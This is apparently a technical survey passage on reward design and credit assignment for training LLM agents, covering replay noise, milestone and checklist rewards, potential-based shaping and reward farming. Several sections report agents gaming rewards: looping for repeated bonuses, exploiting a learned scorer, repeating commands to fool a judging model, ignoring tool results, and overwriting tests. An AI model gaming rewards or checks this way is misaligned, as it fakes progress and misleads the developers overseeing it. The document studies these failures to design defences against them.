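Even a replay with the same random seeds can give a different result. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured this with three models on grade-school maths problems. The study chose points where the model's two most likely next tokens had similar probabilities, then compared continuations from each to see which token led to more correct answers.

He resumed the model from its stored internal state, then resubmitted exactly the same batch of requests. Whether the credit was positive, negative or zero differed between the two runs in 9–23% of comparable cases. Feeding the text back into the model, as VinePPO and many other methods do, raised this rate by another 14–28 percentage points. Most changes were to or from zero, and switches between positive and negative were much rarer.

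The disagreements come from rounding. GPUs add numbers in a different order depending on how the software batches requests. The order affects the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks. When Matteson switched to batch-invariant software, which keeps the order fixed, all disagreements disappeared in the one configuration he tested.

The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they have little effect on averages over many points. They matter more when a method uses a few noisy estimates to select important tokens. The experiments didn't involve agents, whose tools and web pages would add more variation.

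### Controls for an agent's training runs

Rerunning identical branches, as Zhang recommends, shows how much of a difference could be noise. After the right search, two continuations of the same branch end differently 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If continuations from two different actions end differently no more often than this, the comparison doesn't show that the choice matters.

Sharing random events between branches makes comparisons more precise. If outages hit the right and wrong searches independently, the difference in their results has a variance of 0.30. If both branches face the same outages, the variance falls to 0.24, so the comparison needs 20% fewer continuations. Zhang notes that sharing randomness doesn't change the average difference. Sharing the language model's seeds helps less once the two transcripts diverge, because the model is then choosing between different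 tokens.

Logs should record tool errors, response times, page versions, test results and the seed of any simulated user. These records also help agents that learn by writing notes to themselves. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 model endpoints on 256 invented tasks, each with two tools, one more reliable than the other. After the better tool failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson from the log. Models that read this lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The increase was about 4 percentage points when the log stated that failures were independent, and about 18 when it didn't.

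Rerunning a suspicious failure from different points can show where the bad luck came from. For rollout D, the results would be:

| What the developer reruns | Chance of success | What the variation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final scoring | 0% | Errors in scoring, such as a flaky test |
| The exchange request | 90% | Faults in the shop's response |
| Everything after opening the order | 50% | The agent's choices as well as faults |

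Reruns can bias the training data if they replace only failures. Giving every failed continuation one more try would raise the success rate after the right search from 90% to 99%, and after the wrong search from 30% to 51%. The gap would shrink from 60 to 48 percentage points. To avoid this, developers can choose which attempts to rerun before seeing the results, or use reruns only for diagnosis.

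### How many continuations a small difference takes

The earlier rule of thumb, 2/d² continuations per action, comes from the standard error of a difference between two success rates. With n independent continuations for each action, it is:

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

For success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the variances of the two outcomes sum to 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. For the difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.025, which requires 0.4975 / 0.025² = 796 continuations per action, close to the rule's 800. Running about 1,600 continuations across both actions from the middle of a 64-step task would take about 51,000 environment calls.

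Even then, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.05 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,560 continuations per action. Direct replays are therefore most useful for decisions that may change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

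## Designing milestone, partial-progress and checklist rewards

Detecting a small effect by replay takes hundreds of continuations. A developer who already knows what progress looks like can avoid running them by writing a check for it and rewarding a step as soon as the check passes. The quality of the credit then depends on how well the developer understands what counts as progress.

Three designs are common. A milestone reward gives credit for reaching a subgoal, such as opening the right product's page. A partial-progress reward gives credit for the share of the final result that is correct, such as tests passed or database fields matched. A checklist reward gives credit for each completed item on a written list, such as "asked the customer to confirm the size".

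| Reward | Who specifies it | How the check works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A developer who knows the route to success, or a program that can solve the task | Code looks for a state, an event or a correct move | Valid routes that skip the milestone |
| Partial progress | Whoever wrote the tests or the target state | Code compares the final state with the target | Which step made each part correct, and how much the missing part matters |
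| Checklist | An expert or a language model | Code checks observable facts, and a judging model handles the rest | Anything the list leaves out |

### Milestones and solver checks

Milestones suit tasks whose stages come in a fixed order. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains agents to write programs that import libraries, load data, build a model, train it and run it on test data. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each completed stage adds 0.1. A separate copy of the language model inserts a print statement after each stage, and a text search checks the output for the printed messages. If the agent inserted the print statements itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

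A program that can solve the whole task can also check every move. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a move the program would choose, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one. Its method, VPR, has the agent propose four actions in each state and compares each action's reward with the average of the four. The environment then executes one of the highest-scoring actions. The table shows success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model.

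| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| VPR | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The solver itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

These gains are large, but the methods used different amounts of computation, and Yuan and colleagues did not test the simpler option of training the agent to imitate the solver. The reward also gives every wrong move 0, so in Sokoban a harmless detour scores the same as a push that traps a box in a corner. Label accuracy matters too, since randomly swapping the +1 and 0 labels on 20% of legal moves cut the Sokoban result to 14.6%.

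*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that such solvers work only for specific tasks in controlled environments. For customer service, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model as an approximate solver and rewarded actions that matched its choices. On held-out τ²-bench tasks, the trained agent succeeded on 46.4% of airline tasks and 55.3% of retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for GRPO. In telecom, which the agent hadn't trained on, it succeeded on 22.5% of tasks, only slightly above the untrained model's 20.2%.

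### Partial credit for the final state

Coding tasks usually have two kinds of tests. The first kind checks the requested change and fails at the start, while the second checks existing behaviour and should keep passing. *CodeLift* (2026) notes that the second kind usually far outnumbers the first, which distorts a simple pass rate. With 12 tests of the first kind and 100 of the second, an agent that changes nothing scores 100/112, or 89%.

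*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) rewards each attempt with the fraction of requested checks it passes, but gives zero if the attempt breaks any existing test. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing test earns nothing. The reward can therefore rank attempts even when none fully succeeds. It still depends on good tests, and Han and colleagues warn that a patch can pass incomplete tests without doing what the issue asked for.

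The amount of partial progress varies widely between tasks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, failed attempts passed 52–66% of test cases on average. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found no partial progress on 48 software repairs from SWE-bench. Two thirds of the repairs had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. On the rest, none of the 156 rollouts from a 30-billion-parameter model passed any of the target tests.

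Partial credit can also narrow the gap in reward between success and failure. Suppose the shop's exchange record has three fields: the order, the item to return and the replacement. C's wrong exchange gets only the replacement wrong and earns 0.67, while D's timeout leaves no record and earns nothing. The value after a wrong search rises from 0.3 to 0.74, while the value after the right search stays at 0.9, so the gap between the searches shrinks from 0.6 to 0.16. If the record had more than ten fields and only the replacement were wrong, submitting the wrong exchange would earn a higher reward than going back to look for the right product.

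Partial scores can rise much more than full success rates. After training on maths and the three puzzles with VPR, a model's average partial score on WebShop rose from 8.3 to 42.0 out of 100, while its rate of fully correct purchases rose from 0.9% to 1.3%.

### Checklists that code can verify

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to help agents that almost never succeed. In early rollouts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successful attempt. Yet human annotators and a judging model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure is generous, since an action could count as useful merely because the environment accepted it.

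A language model writes 15 yes/no rules for each benchmark before training begins. Five detect new evidence, five detect useful operations, and five detect invalid or repeated actions. Code fills in each task's details and checks every step against the rules, so training requires no judging model. On WebShop, for example, a rule can detect that the agent has selected an option the customer requested.

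The reward for a step has two parts:

reward = (1 − λ) × score for all rules met now + λ × score for positive rules met for the first time

Rules for invalid actions subtract from the first part. If λ = 0.8 and a positive rule is worth 0.2, meeting the rule for the first time earns 0.2 and meeting it again earns 0.04. TRCA adds these rewards to the final reward. It compares the discounted returns of actions taken in similar states, as GiGPO does, and adds the GRPO advantage.

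The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. GraphGPO is the method that rewards steps toward a successful state.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

The GiGPO figures are the original ones. The GiGPO rerun did better than TRCA on ALFWorld but worse on WebShop, so the evidence for checklists is stronger on WebShop. Rewarding only first-time progress (λ = 1) lowered the smaller model's ALFWorld result from 92.0% to 88.3%, possibly because it also removed the penalties for invalid actions.

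TRCA's rules don't check whether the evidence is correct. On question-answering tasks, a rule checks whether a retrieved passage relates to the question but doesn't compare it with the known answer. A passage with a plausible wrong answer could therefore earn the same reward as one with the right answer.

Checklists for open-ended work usually need a judging model. *DRACO* (2026) tells the model that writes its checklists to drop criteria that are vague or that almost every attempt meets. *Bank-World* (2026), an evaluation of banking agents, combines fixed checks with judged items and gives zero if the agent fails a mandatory check. On its multi-turn tasks, Opus had the highest average score with Sol as the judge, but Gemini narrowly led with Opus as the judge. The differences were within the margin of error, so a developer should try a second judge before trusting small differences in scores.

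### A worked case: rewarding tool calls in customer service

Sensible-looking rewards can still train the wrong behaviour. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls and a target database state. After their first rewards performed badly, they analysed 5,952 rollouts to see which types of step were associated with success:

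| Type of step | First reward | Passing rollouts (%) | Failing rollouts (%) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a correct call | 1.0 | 68.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 0.5–0.99 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 0.5 or more |
| Read-only lookup | 0.3 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Message only | 0 | – | – | – |
| Error | −0.1 | 12.0 | 88.0 | −0.1 |
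| Duplicate call | −0.2 | – | – | – |

The procedure, Iterative Reward Calibration (IRC), sets each reward in proportion to its correlation with success, or to zero if the correlation is weak. It then checks whether the resulting advantages have the intended sign and repeats if they don't. The new values follow this rule only loosely. Errors have the strongest link with failure in the table but keep a penalty of just 0.1. The percentages also seem to mix two measures, because some rows add up to 100 and others don't, so the gaps between them aren't directly comparable.

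### How positive rewards became negative advantages

The first version used MT-GRPO, which compares each step's reward with the rewards other rollouts received at the same step number:

credit = sum of normalized step rewards from this step onward + normalized final reward

Most rollouts contain lookups, so subtracting the group's average left only about +0.05 of the 0.3 reward. In a failing rollout, the final reward contributed about −0.87, so the total was negative and training made the lookup less likely. Calls with some correct arguments also went from +0.11 to −0.11 on average.

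This is the same kind of error that GRPO makes with D's right search, and it can average out over many rollouts. Comparing rewards by step number can cause a more lasting error. Suppose the list of correct calls for the order exchange contains only the exchange request, and C's wrong request gets a reward of 0.83 because two of its three arguments are right. The table shows the credit for the fourth step of each rollout.

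| Rollout | Fourth step | Original credit | Recalibrated credit | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct request; succeeds | +1.75 | +1.67 | 0 |
| B | Back to the order | −0.68 | +0.82 | +0.2 |
| C | Wrong exchange submitted | −0.83 | −1.44 | −0.3 |
| D | Correct request; times out | −0.25 | −1.05 | 0 |

Going back has a reward of 0.3, but its original credit is negative because the other rollouts submit requests worth 0.83 or 1 at that point. B's later steps add nothing because there are no other rollouts to compare them with. If B had failed after going back, the credit for going back would have been −2.26. Going back succeeds half the time, so its average credit with these step rewards is −1.47, while C's wrong exchange averages −0.61 over the same two cases. The original scheme would therefore favour submitting the wrong exchange over going back.

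The recalibrated version changes the formula as well as the rewards:

credit = normalized(discounted step rewards + discounted final reward) + 0.3 × normalized final reward

It sums the rewards that follow a step, with a discount of 0.9, before comparing rollouts, so going back gets credit for the later correct request. The new rewards alone wouldn't correct the sign, because B would still get −0.71 with the original formula. Neither version corrects for the bad luck in D's request.

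### How much recalibration helped

Modecrua and colleagues tested each 30-billion-parameter model on 50 different airline tasks, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Final reward only, GRPO | 54.0 |
| Final reward only, MT-GRPO | 68.0 |
| First step rewards, MT-GRPO | 54.0 |
| Step rewards with the new formula | 56.5 |
| IRC | 69.5 |

The naive dense rewards scored 14 points below the final reward alone, but Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of this gap to a lower learning rate, 25% to updates on uninformative steps and 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. By their estimate, the rewards account for about 4 of the 14 points. No controlled run separates the three causes, and the dense run also trained for 187 updates instead of 60.

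The two runs with only a final reward also differed by 14 points, even though the MT-GRPO formula gives every step the same credit as GRPO when all step rewards are zero. This suggests that training settings matter a great deal.

IRC's lead over the final reward alone is just 1.5 points, or 139 successes against 136 out of 200. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

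√[ (0.695 × 0.305 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 200 ] = 0.046

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −8 to +11 points. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so 200 attempts at 50 tasks contain less information than 200 separate tasks would. Using the same tasks for both models could reduce the uncertainty, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated without the results for each task. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. The experiment gives good reason to check rewards before training, but it doesn't show that calibrated rewards work better than the final reward alone.

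### When a step reward adds useful variation

A step reward can help GRPO when it distinguishes attempts that the final reward treats as equal. Li and Shi express this as a variance. If O is an attempt's final reward, Φ its total step reward and β the weight on the step reward, the combined reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within a group G is:

Var_G(R) = Var_G(O) + β² Var_G(Φ) + 2β Cov_G(O, Φ)

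The covariance is positive when attempts with more step reward succeed more often. In a dead group, the variance of O and the covariance are both zero, so only β² Var_G(Φ) remains. If every attempt also earns the same step reward, that term is zero too, and the group provides no learning signal.

Suppose Φ is 1 for attempts that find the right product and 0 for the others, with β = 0.5. For rollouts A to D, the variance is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.125, or about 0.42. In a dead group with two attempts like C and two like D, the variance is 0.0625, all from the step reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β in a dead group, as with the rubric scores of Han and colleagues, so a smaller β doesn't limit the effect of a bad step reward there.

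Li and Shi also require a progress reward to rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task, because even random rewards would vary. In theorem proving, they rewarded each reduction in the number of goals left to prove. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 with the final reward alone. On the SWE-bench repairs, a progress reward added no variation because no rollout passed a target test.

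### Penalizing bad actions

Some bad actions are easier to detect than progress. A program can detect that an agent deleted a database or phoned a customer outside business hours, even if it can't determine whether the call was useful. The final reward may not penalize such actions and may even encourage them, because a forbidden shortcut can still complete the task. Early in training, some attempts usually break a rule while others don't, so a penalty can provide a training signal even when every attempt fails the task.

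In *RLVP*, a program penalizes the specific action that broke a rule and rewards the corresponding good action. For example, it can penalize changing a file without reading it first and reward reading it. *RLVP* normalizes these step rewards separately from the final reward so that neither dominates.

Li and Shi tested a penalty for harmful commands on TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks in a command-line environment. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five seeds for a 4-billion-parameter model.

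| Measure | Final reward only | With the harm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Task success (%) | 12.2 ± 7.6 | 9.7 ± 6.0 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, and the agent didn't achieve this by doing less. The success rates are not statistically different, but both are close to zero. At two standard errors, the change in success could be anywhere from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6, so the test can't establish that the penalty wouldn't reduce a more capable agent's success. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, which makes independent replication especially valuable.

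An agent whose only reward is a penalty can learn to do nothing. In the order exchange, an agent that received only −1 for each wrong exchange would get the best possible score if it never submitted anything. Li and Shi observed this in theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model, where training only on a penalty for invalid proof steps reduced success to almost zero in all three runs. Adding credit for progress, still without a final reward, prevented the collapse in only one of three runs.

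Rules also work poorly when the hard part is understanding what someone wants. On τ-bench's airline tasks, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to avoid necessary tool calls. More specific rules prevented this but never beat the final reward alone on average. Training the agent on its own judgments was worse and reduced success to zero, even though it could identify many failed attempts.

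No reward can reinforce an action the agent never tries. In another test, the agent had to read a permissions file before it could edit a protected one, but it never read the permissions file on its own. Every method that relied only on rewards failed, but with a single demonstration added, the agent succeeded on every held-out task.

### A design checklist

1. Keep the final reward, and make sure no combination of step rewards can make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.
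2. Run each check on known successes, including unusual ones. If many valid attempts miss a milestone, remove it or accept other routes.
3. Score the starting state. If doing nothing earns partial credit, subtract it or count only the requested changes.
4. Turn requirements that the agent must never break into conditions for receiving any credit.
5. Collect a few dozen groups of rollouts before training, and measure how much each step reward varies within groups, especially those where every attempt fails.
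6. Compare the success rates that follow different actions from similar states. A type of step can be necessary in every attempt and still have no correlation with success.
7. Calculate the final advantages for a clean success, a recovery, a wrong submission and an unlucky failure. Check their signs after all normalization.
8. Pair each penalty with credit for a better action the agent already takes sometimes, or add demonstrations of it. During training, watch for a drop in completed attempts.
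9. Repeat the rewarded actions on purpose to see whether they keep paying, then compare training with and without the step rewards at the same learning rate and number of updates.

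## Preventing agents from farming intermediate rewards

If an agent receives a step reward every time it repeats an action, it can collect more reward by repeating that action than by finishing the task. Suppose the developer of the order-exchange agent adds a reward of 0.2 for opening the order and gives it on every visit. The agent can then run a wrong search and go back to the order to earn another 0.2. Six of these detours earn 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for a correct exchange. With a 50-step limit, the agent could make 24 detours and collect 5 in total, including the reward for the first visit, without submitting a request.

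An agent farms an intermediate reward when it collects the reward repeatedly without advancing the task. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case, in which a simulated bicycle rider received a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

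### How farming begins

With a bonus of 0.2 for every opening, rollouts A to D earn 1.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. GRPO gives B an advantage of +1.17 and A only +0.81, so from the first update the attempt with a detour gets more credit than the clean success. The bonus has no benefit to offset this. Opening the order always works, so every attempt earns the first 0.2 and GRPO subtracts it with the group mean, which leaves only the bonuses for repeat openings to affect training.

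Farming can also emerge as the agent improves. At first, the agent goes back after 60% of wrong searches. Counting future openings, a wrong search is then worth 0.5 and the right one 0.9, so accurate step-level credit favours the right search. If the agent learns to go back 90% of the time, a wrong search is worth 1.13, while the right one is still worth 0.9. Once the agent goes back more than about 82% of the time, a wrong search is worth more than the right one, and training teaches the agent to search for the wrong product on purpose.

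### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of step reward that makes such loops unprofitable. The developer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change from one state to the next:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are. They also proved a converse, that for any step reward without this form, there is some environment where adding it makes the agent prefer a worse policy.

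The proof of the first part rests on telescoping. Over n steps from state s to the end of the attempt, the discounted step rewards add up to:

[γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s)] + γ [γ Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿ Φ(end) − Φ(s)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s) remains, so the new action value is:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

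The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The state's value falls by the same amount, so each action's advantage also stays the same. This holds for any policy, including the half-trained ones developers work with in practice.

In the order exchange, let Φ be 0.2 when the order is open and 0 everywhere else, with no discount. Opening the order still earns 0.2. A wrong search leaves the order and earns −0.2, and going back earns +0.2, so the detour earns 0 in total. The right search also earns −0.2, so this potential gives little information about the task. The state's true value is a better choice for Φ. The final reward and F then add up to the TD error at each step, which is +0.4 for the right search and −0.2 for the wrong one.

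### Where the guarantee breaks down

A learned potential must stay fixed while it scores an attempt. If a scoring model gives the open order 0.2 when the agent leaves and an updated version gives it 0.3 when the agent returns, the detour earns 0.1. A judging model can cause the same problem by giving different scores to the same transcript. Scoring each state once and using that score both when the agent arrives and when it leaves restores the cancellation. A poor potential can still make training noisier, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

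The potential at the end matters just as much. Suppose a model has learned to assign a potential of 0.8 to any page that reads "exchange submitted". The agent would then gain 0.8 from making a wrong exchange, but nothing from telling the customer that the product is unavailable. Setting the potential to zero at every ending, successful or not, removes this incentive. The telescoping credit in TRACE doesn't zero the final potential, so its total depends on how predictable the answer has become by the end.

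Developers may overlook that a step limit also ends the episode. If the software just stops there, an agent with the order open keeps its 0.2. When the order has less than a 20% chance of success, waiting would then yield more reward than trying. The last step should therefore subtract the current potential, as at any other ending. F should also include γ when rewards are discounted. Leaving it out gives the agent (1 − γ)Φ for each step it spends in a state, or 0.01 per step for the open order at γ = 0.95.

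Correct shaping often has no effect on group methods. Without a discount, F changes the total reward of every rollout in a GRPO group by −Φ(s₁), and subtracting the group mean removes this change. A group whose rollouts all earned the same reward therefore still has zero advantages. GiGPO compares returns from the same state, so −Φ(s) cancels there too. Shaping makes a difference mainly with a critic and a low λ, where it has the same effect as adding Φ to the critic's predictions. This helps if the critic is still inaccurate and Φ is a good initial estimate of the value.

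Normalizing each step separately, as MT-GRPO does, can reward farming again. With the potential of 0.2, all four rollouts earn −0.2 for their search at the third step, which normalizes to 0. At the fourth step, B earns +0.2 for going back and the others earn 0. These rewards normalize to +1.73 for B and −0.58 for the rest, so B's detour earns +1.73 instead of 0. To prevent this, the step rewards have to be added up before any normalization.

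### Exploitation in language agents

*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score each step between −1 and 1, so that the scores in an attempt add up to its final reward. It then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with GRPO, using only the sum of these scores as the reward. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average dense reward kept rising.

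The final reward never exceeds 1, but the scores for ten steps can add up to almost 10. The scorer was trained to match the final reward only on recorded attempts, so its totals can become inaccurate when the agent behaves differently. The experiment shows that the agent exploited the scorer, but it doesn't identify which actions earned the extra reward, so it doesn't show that the agent repeated actions in a loop.

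*Lean4AgenticRL* rewards software agents for each completed stage of a plan, and a language model judges whether some of the conditions are met. To prevent gaming, a program also penalizes empty or repeated commands. The paper gives the example of an agent that reruns the same test command several times so that the judge counts the reruns as repeated attempts at a fix. In the experiment without the penalty, the agent learned to game the judge by, for example, printing fixed text and repeating commands that only read files or did nothing.

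When the agent was trained without the penalty, repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and it made 18.7% more tool calls than an agent trained with the penalty. It solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the agent trained with the penalty solved 56.0%. That gap is about two standard errors for a 500-task benchmark, not counting variation between training runs.

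The agent exploited the stage reward even though the reward was too small to make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. Steps in failed attempts scored between −1.2 and −0.8, and steps in successful attempts scored between 0.5 and 1.5. But the method used stage rewards in groups where every attempt failed. In those groups, as with SWE-TRACE's rubric scores, even a small reward can cause large updates.

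The agent in Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, is itself a judging model, which searches for evidence before deciding which of two long answers is better. Hu and colleagues reward it for correct verdicts and for choosing suitable search tools. When they paid the tool reward regardless of the verdict, the agent searched too much in both training and evaluation. When they removed the tool reward altogether, it became lazy, often skipping the tools and answering directly, and its accuracy dropped. Their solution pays the tool reward only for correct verdicts:

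reward = C × (1 + λU)

C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, U is the score for tool choice, and the weight λ is 0.5. Doubling λ made no statistically significant difference, so the condition on success mattered more than the weight.

### Gaming rewards for the final result

Agents can still game their rewards when step rewards are removed. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) studied research agents trained only on correct formatting and the final answer. It defines tool-call hacking as earning a high reward with reasoning that doesn't depend on what the tools return. One of the paper's baselines, DeepResearcher+, could search the web, open pages and query a knowledge graph. After training, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page.

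Using only a few tools can be efficient, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the agent ignored the results. Ma and colleagues also replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information, while the agent trained with their method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They report that this difference was consistent, but they give only one example and don't measure how often it occurred.

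One method makes the agent state whether each tool result was helpful and cite the passages it used. During training, a program sometimes replaces cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the agent for becoming less confident that the result was helpful. For example, if the probability of "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. For results that the agent called unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the same probability. This tests the agent's stated judgment of the evidence more directly than whether the final answer depends on that evidence.

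The agent trained with this method answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions and 78.0% of 2Wiki questions correctly, according to a judging model, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for DeepResearcher+. The rewards may not explain the whole improvement, because the new agent was first fine-tuned on attempts by GPT-5, though fine-tuning alone reached only 45.5% and 41.9%.

In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent clicks through simulated app screens and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. Even with this final-only reward, the researchers had to change the agent's available actions to counter reward hacking. An agent can also exploit a final reward if the check behind it is weak. If the shop's checker accepted the agent's message that the exchange was complete, the agent could earn the full reward by sending that message immediately. Checking the shop's database instead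 would close this loophole.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried denser rewards on coding problems where the model could cheat by overwriting the tests, but got no clear results.

### What each remedy gives up

The table shows the total reward for four attempts at the order exchange under different rules for the 0.2 bonus. A failure means the agent submitted the wrong exchange.

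| Rule | Clean success | Six detours, then success | Six detours, then failure | Failure without going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every opening | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Pay for the first opening only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pay for changes in potential | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for every opening, but only in successful attempts | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for every opening, minus 0.3 for each repeat | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
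| Final reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest remedy is to reward each milestone only once. This can still provide a signal in a dead group if some attempts reach the milestone and others don't. But the developer has to define the milestone narrowly, because a bonus for the first visit to each order would let the agent earn 0.2 from every order in the shop. An agent that fixes a test and then breaks it again would also keep its bonus. Even a small reward for repeats can add up. In the earlier TRCA example, meeting a rule again earned 0.04, so 25 repeats would match a final reward of 1.

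Rewarding net progress also penalizes the agent when it loses ground. The strict form of this method sets the potential to zero at the end of the trajectory, which removes the extra signal in dead groups. A developer can recover that signal by not setting the final potential to zero. The agent still gains no net reward from loops, but it may now prefer a safe, partly finished attempt to a risky one that could succeed.

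Gating on success stops the agent from earning anything by farming in failed attempts. As the table shows, it doesn't stop detours in successful attempts, so it needs a cap on the total bonus. Hu and colleagues cap theirs at half the reward for a correct verdict. Gating also removes the step reward from every attempt in an all-failure group, where developers often want it most. *Proof-of-Use* limits repetition by averaging its citation scores over the steps instead of adding them up, so additional citations don't raise the total, even when they are useful.

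Penalizing repetition requires a definition of what counts as a repeat. *Lean4AgenticRL* penalizes the third identical command in a row, but an agent alternating between a wrong search and the open order would never trigger that rule. It also penalizes any command that the agent reruns within the same stage without having changed the environment. This second rule would penalize the detours, but also B's useful return to the order, and it could discourage agents from checking whether a slow job has finished.

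A penalty can be too large. In the order exchange, if the current agent lost more than 0.3 in net reward each time it went back, going back would be worth less to it than submitting the wrong exchange. Strong penalties can also lead to the inaction seen in theorem proving.

### Returning to the final reward

A developer can also use dense rewards early and the final reward later. *Proof-of-Use* does this for part of its reward, by shifting weight from how well the evidence supports the answer to whether the answer is correct. The timing of the shift depends on the agent's recent accuracy rather than a fixed training step. Weighting the two rewards equally throughout training slowed early progress and lowered the final result. The citation and evidence rewards stay in place, so the agent never trains on the final reward alone.

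RSPO separates the two rewards more completely. It copies the agent, trains the copy on the dense reward for three updates, and collects the copy's attempts. It then replaces the dense rewards for those attempts with the actual final rewards. The original agent trains only on the final reward, using a mixture of the copy's attempts (one eighth) and its own (seven eighths). Each cycle starts with a fresh copy, which limits how much any copy can learn to exploit the scorer.

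The table shows success rates in percent without and with RSPO, averaged over three seeds.

| Base method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 to 74.7 | 65.1 to 70.6 | 78.4 to 80.2 | 68.5 to 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 to 90.4 | 67.4 to 75.3 | 92.4 to 95.3 | 75.3 to 77.3 |
| PPO | 68.0 to 76.6 | 57.3 to 69.3 | 80.7 to 83.1 | 70.6 to 74.0 |

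RSPO improved all twelve results, but it also trains the copy for as many updates as the agent, which could explain the gains. The fairest comparison is with a version that trains the copy on the final reward instead of the dense reward. With GRPO and the smaller model on WebShop, that version reached 64.1%, compared with 70.6% for RSPO and 65.1% for plain GRPO, so the extra training alone didn't help. The dense reward seems to have led the copy to useful attempts that the agent wouldn't have found, although results varied by about 4 to 6 points between seeds.

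The choice of attempts mattered even more. RSPO favours attempts with the highest final rewards, and choosing attempts at random instead reduced success to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many failures that the copy collects early in training.

If the switch to the final reward comes after the agent has stopped succeeding, every rollout in each group fails and gets zero advantage, so the final reward can't correct the agent. Useless detours may also remain after the switch, because GRPO gives A and B the same advantage when both succeed. Removing them takes a discount or a small penalty per step.

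### Warning signs to plot

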